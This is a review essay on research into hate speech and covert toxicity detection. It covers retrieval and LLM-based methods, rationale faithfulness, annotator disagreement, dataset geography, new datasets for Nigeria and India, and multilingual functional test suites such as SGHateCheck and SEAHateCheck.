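Praising a group for having finally learned to queue is an insult, but it contains no rude word for a classifier to find. In *Improving Covert Toxicity Detection by Retrieving and Generating References*, Lee, Cho, Jin and colleagues (2024) tried to improve detection of such insults by giving classifiers more than the post itself. They tested two additions on two datasets: information from a web search and an LLM's interpretation of the post.

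Searches and interpretations both improved detection, but interpretations helped more. The largest gains came from interpretations based on typical features of covert toxicity, such as humour and irony. This makes sense because a search can explain a name or an event, but the insult is often in what the writer implies about it. An LLM asked to look for irony may also find it in sincere posts, so the method needs testing on harmless posts that mention the same groups.

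*Selective Demonstration Retrieval for Improved Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that LLMs are often oversensitive to mentions of vulnerable groups and flag harmless statements as hateful. It proposes adding labelled examples to the prompt, chosen because they concern similar groups or closely resemble the post being classified. Pustet and colleagues had considered choosing examples by similarity but decided against it because it requires many labelled posts. Anyone with that many could fine-tune a model instead.

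Other researchers have tried to improve the search. *Enhancing LLM-based Hatred and Toxicity Detection with Meta-Toxic Knowledge Graph* (2024) explains that ordinary retrieval looks for documents similar in meaning to the post, so a vaguely worded insult can bring back irrelevant material. This may be one reason why web searches helped Lee and colleagues less. The paper's method searches a graph, a network of linked facts about toxic language, partly to reduce false alarms. By 2026 researchers were using graphs on posts that combine different media. In *Unveiling Covert Toxicity in Multimodal Data via Toxicity Association Graphs* (2026), the method improved every model tested on a new dataset of covert toxicity.

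### Do extracted reasons explain a decision?

A person whose post is removed may want to know why, but most classifiers give only a label. In *Towards Interpretable Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Model-extracted Rationales*, Nirmal, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024) tried to build the reasons into the classifier. These reasons, called rationales, are words or phrases from the post that support calling it hateful.

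Their system, SHIELD, first has GPT-3.5 list the rationales, derogatory terms and swear words in a post. BERT turns this list into a string of numbers. HateBERT, a version of BERT trained on posts from banned Reddit communities, does the same for the whole post. SHIELD joins the two strings, and a small neural network uses the result to decide whether the post is hateful.

| Dataset | Always guessing the commoner label | GPT-3.5 alone | HateBERT | SHIELD |
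|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab | 83.7 | 85.4 | 96 | 96.3 |
| Reddit | 71.6 | 65.1 | 94 | 94.5 |
| Twitter | 62.4 | 60.1 | 56 | 64 |
| YouTube | 66.4 | 58.3 | 71 | 70 |
| Implicit hate | 65.2 | 65.7 | 78 | 78 |

*Accuracy in per cent. The guessing column assumes that each test set has the same mix as its full dataset.*

Nirmal and colleagues wanted to show that adding rationales does not reduce accuracy, and the table broadly supports them. The table is weaker evidence that rationales improve detection. The only large gain was on Twitter, where SHIELD still did little better than guessing. When they replaced the BERT model that processes the list with the similar RoBERTa, accuracy fell to 56.2% and the gain disappeared.

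They also describe SHIELD as "faithfully interpretable". An explanation is faithful if it gives the reasons that actually produced the decision, rather than reasons that merely sound right. They borrowed the idea from an earlier system, FRESH, in which one model picks out the rationales and a second model receives only those, so it has to base its decision on them.

SHIELD drops that restriction. Its classifier also sees the whole post, because Nirmal and colleagues thought the context might be useful. The classifier could therefore ignore the list and still make the same decisions, and HateBERT's nearly identical scores on four of the five datasets show that the list is seldom needed. One could check whether the classifier uses the list by removing it, or swapping it with another post's, and counting how many decisions change. Nirmal and colleagues did not do this and leave better tests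 of faithfulness to future work.

They did measure whether GPT-3.5 picked out the same words as human annotators. On the one dataset with human rationales, the two sets of words had a Jaccard similarity of 60%, meaning that both chose 60% of the words that either chose. That is reasonable agreement, but it measures how plausible the reasons are, not whether the classifier used them. Some of the lists would not help a moderator much. For one tweet about Black Muslims, GPT-3.5 returned only the words for the group.

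SHIELD's rationales may be useful as notes for a human reviewer, but a platform should not present them to users as the reason for a removal.

### Changing targets and counterspeech

Training a classifier on new material can make it worse at its old tasks. Continual learning methods add tasks one after another while limiting this loss. *Towards a Unified Framework for Adaptable Problematic Content Detection via Continual Learning* (Omrani, Salkhordeh Ziabari, Golazizian and colleagues, 2024) combines existing datasets into a benchmark of 84 related tasks that other researchers can extend.

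The benchmark measures performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen harmful post a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Continual learning beat static methods by up to 17% at keeping up with changing content and by up to 4% at adapting to new forms of it. The second gain is small even at its best, so a platform facing an entirely new kind of abuse would probably still need new labels. The benchmark is useful mainly because it rewards a classifier for adapting, while most of the field's tests reward a high score on one fixed dataset.

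To study counterspeech, Poudhar and colleagues (2024) took 1,000 pairs of hateful posts and replies from an existing dataset and labelled each reply's strategy using categories from social science. An LLM given one solved example then identified the strategies with what they call promising accuracy. Such labels could help developers generate a particular kind of reply, which was one of the organisers' aims for the workshop. The labels do not show which strategy works, and to learn that, researchers would have to post the replies and see how the original posters and other readers respond.

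### Twitter after the takeover

Arun, Chhatani and colleagues (2024), in *X-posing Free Speech*, studied what happens when a platform moderates less. They compared tweets from the month before Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter became public, on 28 October 2022, with tweets from the month after. They collected every English tweet, apart from retweets, that contained at least one of 32 slurs or similar terms, about a million tweets in total.

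Most of the "over 10 million tweets" in the abstract came from 6,168 users chosen because they had posted hateful tweets. A classifier judged 288,566 of the slur tweets hateful, and each of these users had posted at least three of them. Arun and colleagues downloaded everything the users posted or shared in the two months, 9.7 million tweets in all. Much of the analysis therefore describes these users and cannot show how ordinary users behaved.

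The paper reports that tweets containing the chosen terms increased by 32.8%, but it also gives daily averages that rose from 15,337 to 16,658, an increase of under 9%. It calls the tweets in the second comparison hateful, but only 288,566 tweets passed the classifier, far too few to produce those averages. Over 63 days, the averages add up almost exactly to the full collection of slur tweets, so the total probably rose by about 9%. The 32.8% figure may be an average of the increases for each term, some of which were over 80%.

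Among the 6,168 users, the share of original tweets that a second classifier labelled hateful rose by 32.6%. The increase was about 50% for racism, religion and disability. Retweets of their hateful posts also spread faster, with new links between users rising from 1,793 to 4,814 a day. Separate groups began to merge, often connected by a few users.

Hateful activity in this group clearly increased, but the study cannot show that weaker moderation caused it because there was no comparison group, such as a similar platform whose owner and rules stayed the same. The month after the takeover also included the US midterm elections, which could have increased political abuse under any owner. Some users may have posted slurs to test or celebrate the new ownership before any rule had changed. Arun and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that they cannot separate the policy's effect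 from the effects of news events and users' perceptions of the change, although they still write in their conclusion that the relaxation "catalyzes" hate speech.

They also had no direct measure of moderation, such as the number of tweets Twitter removed each week. This makes even the rise in slurs hard to interpret, because Twitter's search tool returns only tweets that still exist. If moderators had deleted a larger share of the hateful tweets from the first month than from the second, the second month would look worse even if people had posted the same number in both.

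## What counts as hate speech, and for whom?

Researchers trained and tested almost every classifier described so far on labels supplied by people, but people often disagree about whether a post is hateful. The usual solution is to take the majority answer from several annotators, which treats their opinions as equally good. In *Subjective Isms?*, a WOAH 2024 position paper, Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat argued that this is a mistake for racism, sexism and similar prejudices, which they call "isms".

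### Why hate may differ from offence

Their argument starts with offence, which is a personal reaction. Only the person who feels it knows how strong it is, and it depends on what that person cares about. For example, an American is more likely than a European to be offended by someone burning the US flag, and neither is mistaken.

In their view, hate depends on more than the reader's reaction. A sexist remark draws on a stereotype about what women are or ought to be like, and stereotypes belong to a whole society. Researchers can catalogue them, and people can recognise a stereotype without believing it. Whether a statement expresses one is therefore a fact about the society at a given place and time, even when annotators disagree. Standards can differ between cultures, but one person's disagreement doesn't change them.

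If this is right, a split vote on a racist post needs another explanation. Some annotators may have noticed the racism but not felt offended. Others may agree with the post and not want it called racist, or may lack the experience to recognise the prejudice. Cercas Curry and colleagues cite a study in which white annotators were far worse than Black annotators at identifying anti-Black racism. If most annotators are white, a majority vote could give the wrong label.

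Hate and offence do not always occur together. Many readers would find it kind to say that women need to be protected, so they would not report any offence. Cercas Curry and colleagues still regard the claim as sexist because it suggests that women are inferior. Burning a flag, by contrast, can deeply offend people without expressing a stereotype about them.

They recommend labelling hate and offence separately, recruiting annotators with relevant experience and letting annotators say when they lack it. They also separate both labels from the decision to remove a post. A gendered slur may be out of place in a public debate but acceptable in academic work on swearing.

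### The case for keeping disagreement

Other researchers think disagreement contains useful information. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call hate speech detection highly subjective, with no single objective truth. They point to a study of eight countries in which people differed widely over how harmful sexually explicit language is but agreed about the harm of supporting mass murder. Other studies found that non-Black annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. A majority vote hides such patterns and can discard the views of minorities.

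Röttger and colleagues distinguish two ways of collecting labels. In descriptive annotation, people give their own opinions, which suits a researcher studying what different groups find hateful. In prescriptive annotation, people apply one written rule and set their opinions aside, which suits a platform enforcing its policy. Röttger and colleagues object mainly to datasets that do neither, because vague instructions produce some labels based on opinion and others based on rules, and the mixture is hard to use for either purpose.

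They tested the difference by giving the same 200 tweets to three groups of 20 annotators. Average agreement was 74% in the first group, who said whether they personally felt each tweet was hateful. It was 94% in the second, who applied detailed guidelines, and 73% in the third, who had only a short definition.

These percentages look better than they are, because people who mostly choose the same label will often agree by chance. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the most that was possible:

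κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The first group's chance agreement was about 67%, so its kappa was (0.74 − 0.67)/(1 − 0.67), or about 0.20. The second group's kappa was 0.78 and the third's was 0.15. A short definition did not help people agree, so projects need much fuller guidelines to get consistent labels.

Consistent labels can still be wrong. If guidelines leave out prejudice that sounds like praise, annotators can agree perfectly and all miss it.

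### Who decides what the rule should be?

In practice, the two positions are fairly compatible. Both reject asking a vague question and taking a majority vote, and a platform could include an account of stereotypes in detailed guidelines. But Cercas Curry and colleagues doubt that guidelines can replace experience of the prejudice. They also admit that it may be impossible to recruit people who can recognise every instance, or even to know which characteristics such people should have.

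Neither paper settles who should choose the theory of hate. Röttger and colleagues leave the choice to whoever creates the dataset, but warn that this can ignore marginalised people who have no part in it. They offer no test for whether a consistently applied rule is a bad one. The descriptive approach has no correct answer, so it is also hard to tell a sincere difference of opinion from a careless mistake.

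Cercas Curry and colleagues want researchers to negotiate the boundaries of hate speech with the communities concerned. But members of a community disagree with each other, and someone has to choose whom to ask. Cercas Curry and colleagues also appeal to social norms, which is awkward where prejudice is itself the norm. They can reply that a stereotype exists whether or not most people approve of it, but that does not establish which stereotypes make a statement hateful.

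A written rule seems the better starting point for content moderation, because users can read and challenge it. The harder problem is making sure the people who write and apply the rule understand the speech they are judging.

### Which countries the data represents

The word "Paki" is a neutral abbreviation in Pakistan and a racial slur in the UK. A developer cannot tell from the label "English" which meaning a dataset's annotators had in mind. In *From Languages to Geographies*, another WOAH paper, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) investigated where hate speech datasets come from. They found 143 candidates in eight widely spoken languages and kept the 75 that were documented, obtainable and focused on hate speech.

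English made up all of the datasets in 2016 but only 39% by 2023. These percentages are evidently cumulative, since English accounts for 29 of the full 75 datasets, which is also 39%. Its share of the newest datasets must therefore have been even lower. Arabic came second with 12 datasets. The survey covers only large languages, so it cannot show whether smaller ones are catching up.

Tonneau and colleagues collected the IDs of tweets in 19 English, Arabic and Spanish datasets to find out which countries the tweets came from. They used a tweet's location tag if it had one and otherwise the location on the user's profile, which they converted into a country with Google's software. In a manual check, 92% to 96% of these conversions were correct. They then compared the results with the locations of Twitter users, Facebook and Instagram users, and all speakers of each language.

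| Language | Tweets located | Share of all posts in the surveyed datasets | Main countries | Examples of underrepresented countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50,116 | 8% | US, UK | India, Nigeria, Pakistan |
| Arabic | 247,408 | 52% | Jordan | Egypt, Algeria, Iraq |
| Spanish | 13,273 | 27% | Chile, Spain | Colombia, Venezuela, Peru |

Richer countries were generally overrepresented, partly because Twitter's users are unrepresentative, but individual projects can also have a large effect. Jordan's lead comes largely from the biggest Arabic dataset, whose creators deliberately sampled users there. The English result is the least certain because it covers only 8% of the posts, and people in some countries may be more likely to state their location.

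The annotators' origin was often even less clear. For about two thirds of the Spanish and Arabic datasets, the creators reported where both the posts and the annotators came from, and the two at least partly matched. None of the English datasets had both locations. In one large English dataset, 48% of the crowd workers were from Venezuela. If hate depends on culture, as Cercas Curry and colleagues argue, these omissions make it hard to know whose standards a classifier has learned.

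### Choosing annotators for new datasets

Several WOAH 2024 papers presented datasets for languages and places with little data, and their creators chose annotators in very different ways. For *EkoHate*, Ilevbare, Alabi and colleagues (2024) collected 3,398 tweets from the accounts of three candidates for governor of Lagos and the replies to them. Two computer science students labelled them as normal, abusive, hateful or contemptuous. Neither student was from Lagos or belonged to the candidates' parties, which may have reduced political bias but could also have made them less familiar with local insults. Their agreement was moderate (kappa 0.43), and they met to settle their disagreements.

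Ilevbare and colleagues got an F1 score of 95.1 with two labels, against 70.3 with all four. The two-label task was easier because it combined abusive and hateful tweets into one "offensive" label, and the set of tweets was easier because it left out the 611 contemptuous ones, such as "You will still be voted out of office sir."

The classifier scored 89.2 on hateful tweets when it only had to separate them from normal ones, but 55.4 when abusive tweets were included as a third class. It was good at finding offensive language but often mistook hate for ordinary abuse, as it did with a tweet telling someone to leave Lagos and return to Anambra, another Nigerian state. The authors partly blame the small number of hateful examples.

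Ilevbare and colleagues also say that their dataset works well for political discussions in the US. A classifier trained on it had an average F1 of 62.7 on tweets about the 2020 US election, but its F1 was 87.2 for normal tweets and only 38.3 for hateful ones. On the English dataset with many Venezuelan annotators, its F1 for hateful tweets was 16.8. The classifier's ability to recognise hate in Lagos clearly did not transfer well, and differences in definitions, topics and annotators could all have contributed.

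Three native speakers labelled the 2,000 Facebook comments in HausaHate, another of the workshop's Nigerian datasets. Native speakers are more likely to understand idioms, but they may not belong to the groups under attack. *NaijaHate* (2024) addressed this more directly by recruiting one annotator from each of Nigeria's four largest ethnic groups and giving them extensive guidelines. *AfriHate* (2025) has since used native speakers on a larger scale, covering 15 African languages, including Hausa.

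*The Uli Dataset* (Arora, Jinadoss and colleagues, 2023) came closest to what Cercas Curry and colleagues recommend. It studied gendered abuse in Hindi, Tamil and Indian English, with about 7,600 to 7,900 posts in each language. The annotators were activists and researchers who had experienced such abuse or worked with people affected by it. More than thirty activists and researchers helped shape the definition through interviews and group discussions, and four team members spent three months turning it into guidelines.

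Annotators answered three questions about each post: whether it was gendered abuse when aimed at someone of a marginalised gender or sexuality, whether it was gendered abuse when not aimed at such a person, and whether its language was explicit or aggressive. Arora and colleagues had split the abuse question in two because annotators were imagining different recipients for the same post. They seem to swap the two definitions partway through the paper, so anyone reusing the labels should check which is which.

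Even these annotators often disagreed. On a measure similar to kappa, their agreement about posts aimed at a person of marginalised gender was 0.26 in English, 0.31 in Hindi and 0.41 in Tamil. This suggests that recruiting people with the right experience will not produce agreement by itself. It doesn't refute Cercas Curry and colleagues, since the annotators could not see whom a post addressed and some may have lacked the relevant context. Arora and colleagues published each annotator's labels, not just the majority label. Other researchers can therefore study the disagreement, although about four fifths of the posts had only one annotator.

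The intended use also affected what counted as abuse. Arora and colleagues were building a browser tool that hides posts from its user, and the people they interviewed accepted that it might hide too much. A platform that deleted posts for everyone would have more reason to worry about false alarms. This supports Röttger and colleagues' advice to decide what a dataset is for before instructing annotators.

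Dementieva, Khylenko and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity Classification in Ukrainian*, defined toxicity much more simply, as obscene language. They acknowledge that their work does not cover racism or sexism. One of their toxic examples is a mild complaint, containing a swear word, that Twitter is full of someone's cats. Under Cercas Curry and colleagues' distinction, the labels mark potentially offensive words and are not direct evidence about hate.

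The researchers built the data in three ways. They translated English comments that already had labels, picked out Ukrainian tweets containing words from a list, and paid crowd workers who had passed a Ukrainian test to label tweets. They then trained the same model on each kind of data and tested it on all three.

| Training data | F1 on translated comments | F1 on keyword data | F1 on crowdsourced tweets |
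|---|---|---|---|
| Translated comments | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Keyword data | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| Crowdsourced tweets | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

The model trained on keyword data was nearly perfect on more data of the same kind. On the crowdsourced tweets, half of them toxic, it was right only about 57% of the time, barely better than guessing. Its high score mostly shows that it had learned how the dataset was made. The German Telegram study reduced this risk by sampling messages at random. Dementieva and colleagues found translation the most robust method on unfamiliar data, although some comments that were toxic in English were no longer toxic in Ukrainian.

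### Testing one ability at a time

A functional test avoids some of these problems by using short cases with obvious answers. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives the example of "I hate women", which a classifier should flag, and "I hate pizza", which it should not. If it flags both, it is probably reacting to the word "hate". *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) introduced 29 such tests for English, based on earlier research and interviews with people from civil society.

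Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues (2022), in *Multilingual HateCheck*, extended the method to ten more languages with 36,582 test cases. Native speakers adapted the English sentences and wrote templates that software could fill with the names of different groups. One model scored 84.7 on Spanish posts from a dataset it had trained on, but only 69.5 on the Spanish functional tests. It did especially badly on counterspeech, labelling as hateful most replies that quoted hate speech to condemn it.

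The definition of hate speech in these tests broadly reflects what the authors call "Western legal consensus". For WOAH 2024, *SGHateCheck* (Ng, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) adapted the tests to Singapore. It covered Singlish (the local form of English), Malay, Mandarin and Tamil, and used Singapore's laws to choose the protected groups. ChatGPT and Google Translate drafted the Singlish, Malay and Tamil templates, which bilingual translators checked and often rewrote. The Mandarin templates came from Multilingual HateCheck.

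This produced 21,152 cases, 71% of them hateful. Annotators checked 10,926, and Ng and colleagues discarded the 532 on which there was no majority or the majority disagreed with the intended label. The remaining cases are therefore fairly clear, and a good score on them does not show that a classifier can handle the disputed borderline cases.

Ng and colleagues tested mBERT, a multilingual version of BERT, and four LLMs with about seven billion parameters each. After fine-tuning on English data alone, the five models averaged a macro F1 of 0.31, compared with about 0.22 for labelling every case harmless. Adding Mandarin and Malay training data raised the average to 0.48. The models then averaged 0.59 on Mandarin, 0.54 on Malay, 0.51 on Singlish and 0.29 on Tamil, which was still missing from the training data.

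The results of the individual tests are more informative than these averages. The table gives the percentage of cases that two of the models labelled correctly after training on all three languages.

| Test | Correct label | Mistral, Singlish | Mistral, Mandarin | Mistral, Tamil | SEA-LION, Singlish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threat | Hateful | 87.8 | 94.2 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Implied insult | Hateful | 71.1 | 84.6 | 17.6 | 0.6 |
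| Neutral mention of a group | Not hateful | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.4 | 98.4 |
| Condemnation that quotes hate | Not hateful | 44.2 | 0 | 55.8 | 98.2 |

SEA-LION, an LLM built for Southeast Asian languages, labelled almost everything harmless, which made it look excellent at recognising counterspeech. Mistral could detect hate in Singlish and Mandarin, but it misclassified every Mandarin reply that quoted hate to condemn it. A platform using Mistral could remove the counterspeech that the workshop's organisers wanted to encourage.

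*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, March 2026) added Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Annotators checked 16,415 cases made from templates, and the authors kept the 13,579 that passed a stricter test, including unanimous agreement on the label. They also had an LLM write 19,802 more cases, hoping to capture more slang. These are less reliable. Annotators checked only 400 of them, rated them less natural than the template cases in all four languages and found that 72% met the standard.

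Among models without fine-tuning, OpenAI's o3 had the best F1 in all eight languages of the old and new suites, from 80.2 in Thai to 89.0 in Indonesian. It scored 86.0 in Tamil, where the small models of 2024 had largely failed. The two years' scores are only roughly comparable because the models and training differed, but the improvement is too large to dismiss. Fine-tuning helped the open model Gemma beat o3 in Thai, Vietnamese and Singlish but lowered Gemma's Mandarin score from 77.0 to 65.0.

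The paper names Tagalog as the hardest language in its abstract but Vietnamese in its introduction. The scores support the abstract. Across the 12 models without fine-tuning, Tagalog had the lowest average, about 67, and Vietnamese the highest, about 78. The models also had difficulty with counterspeech and negated hate, which fine-tuning reduced but did not eliminate.

The list of protected groups also changes from country to country. Local experts consulted legislation when choosing the groups. The tests cover age in Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam but not in Indonesia, Malaysia or the Philippines, and only the tests for Thailand cover vulnerable workers. Using the law gives developers a definite rule for each country, but it can leave out groups that legislators have chosen not to protect.
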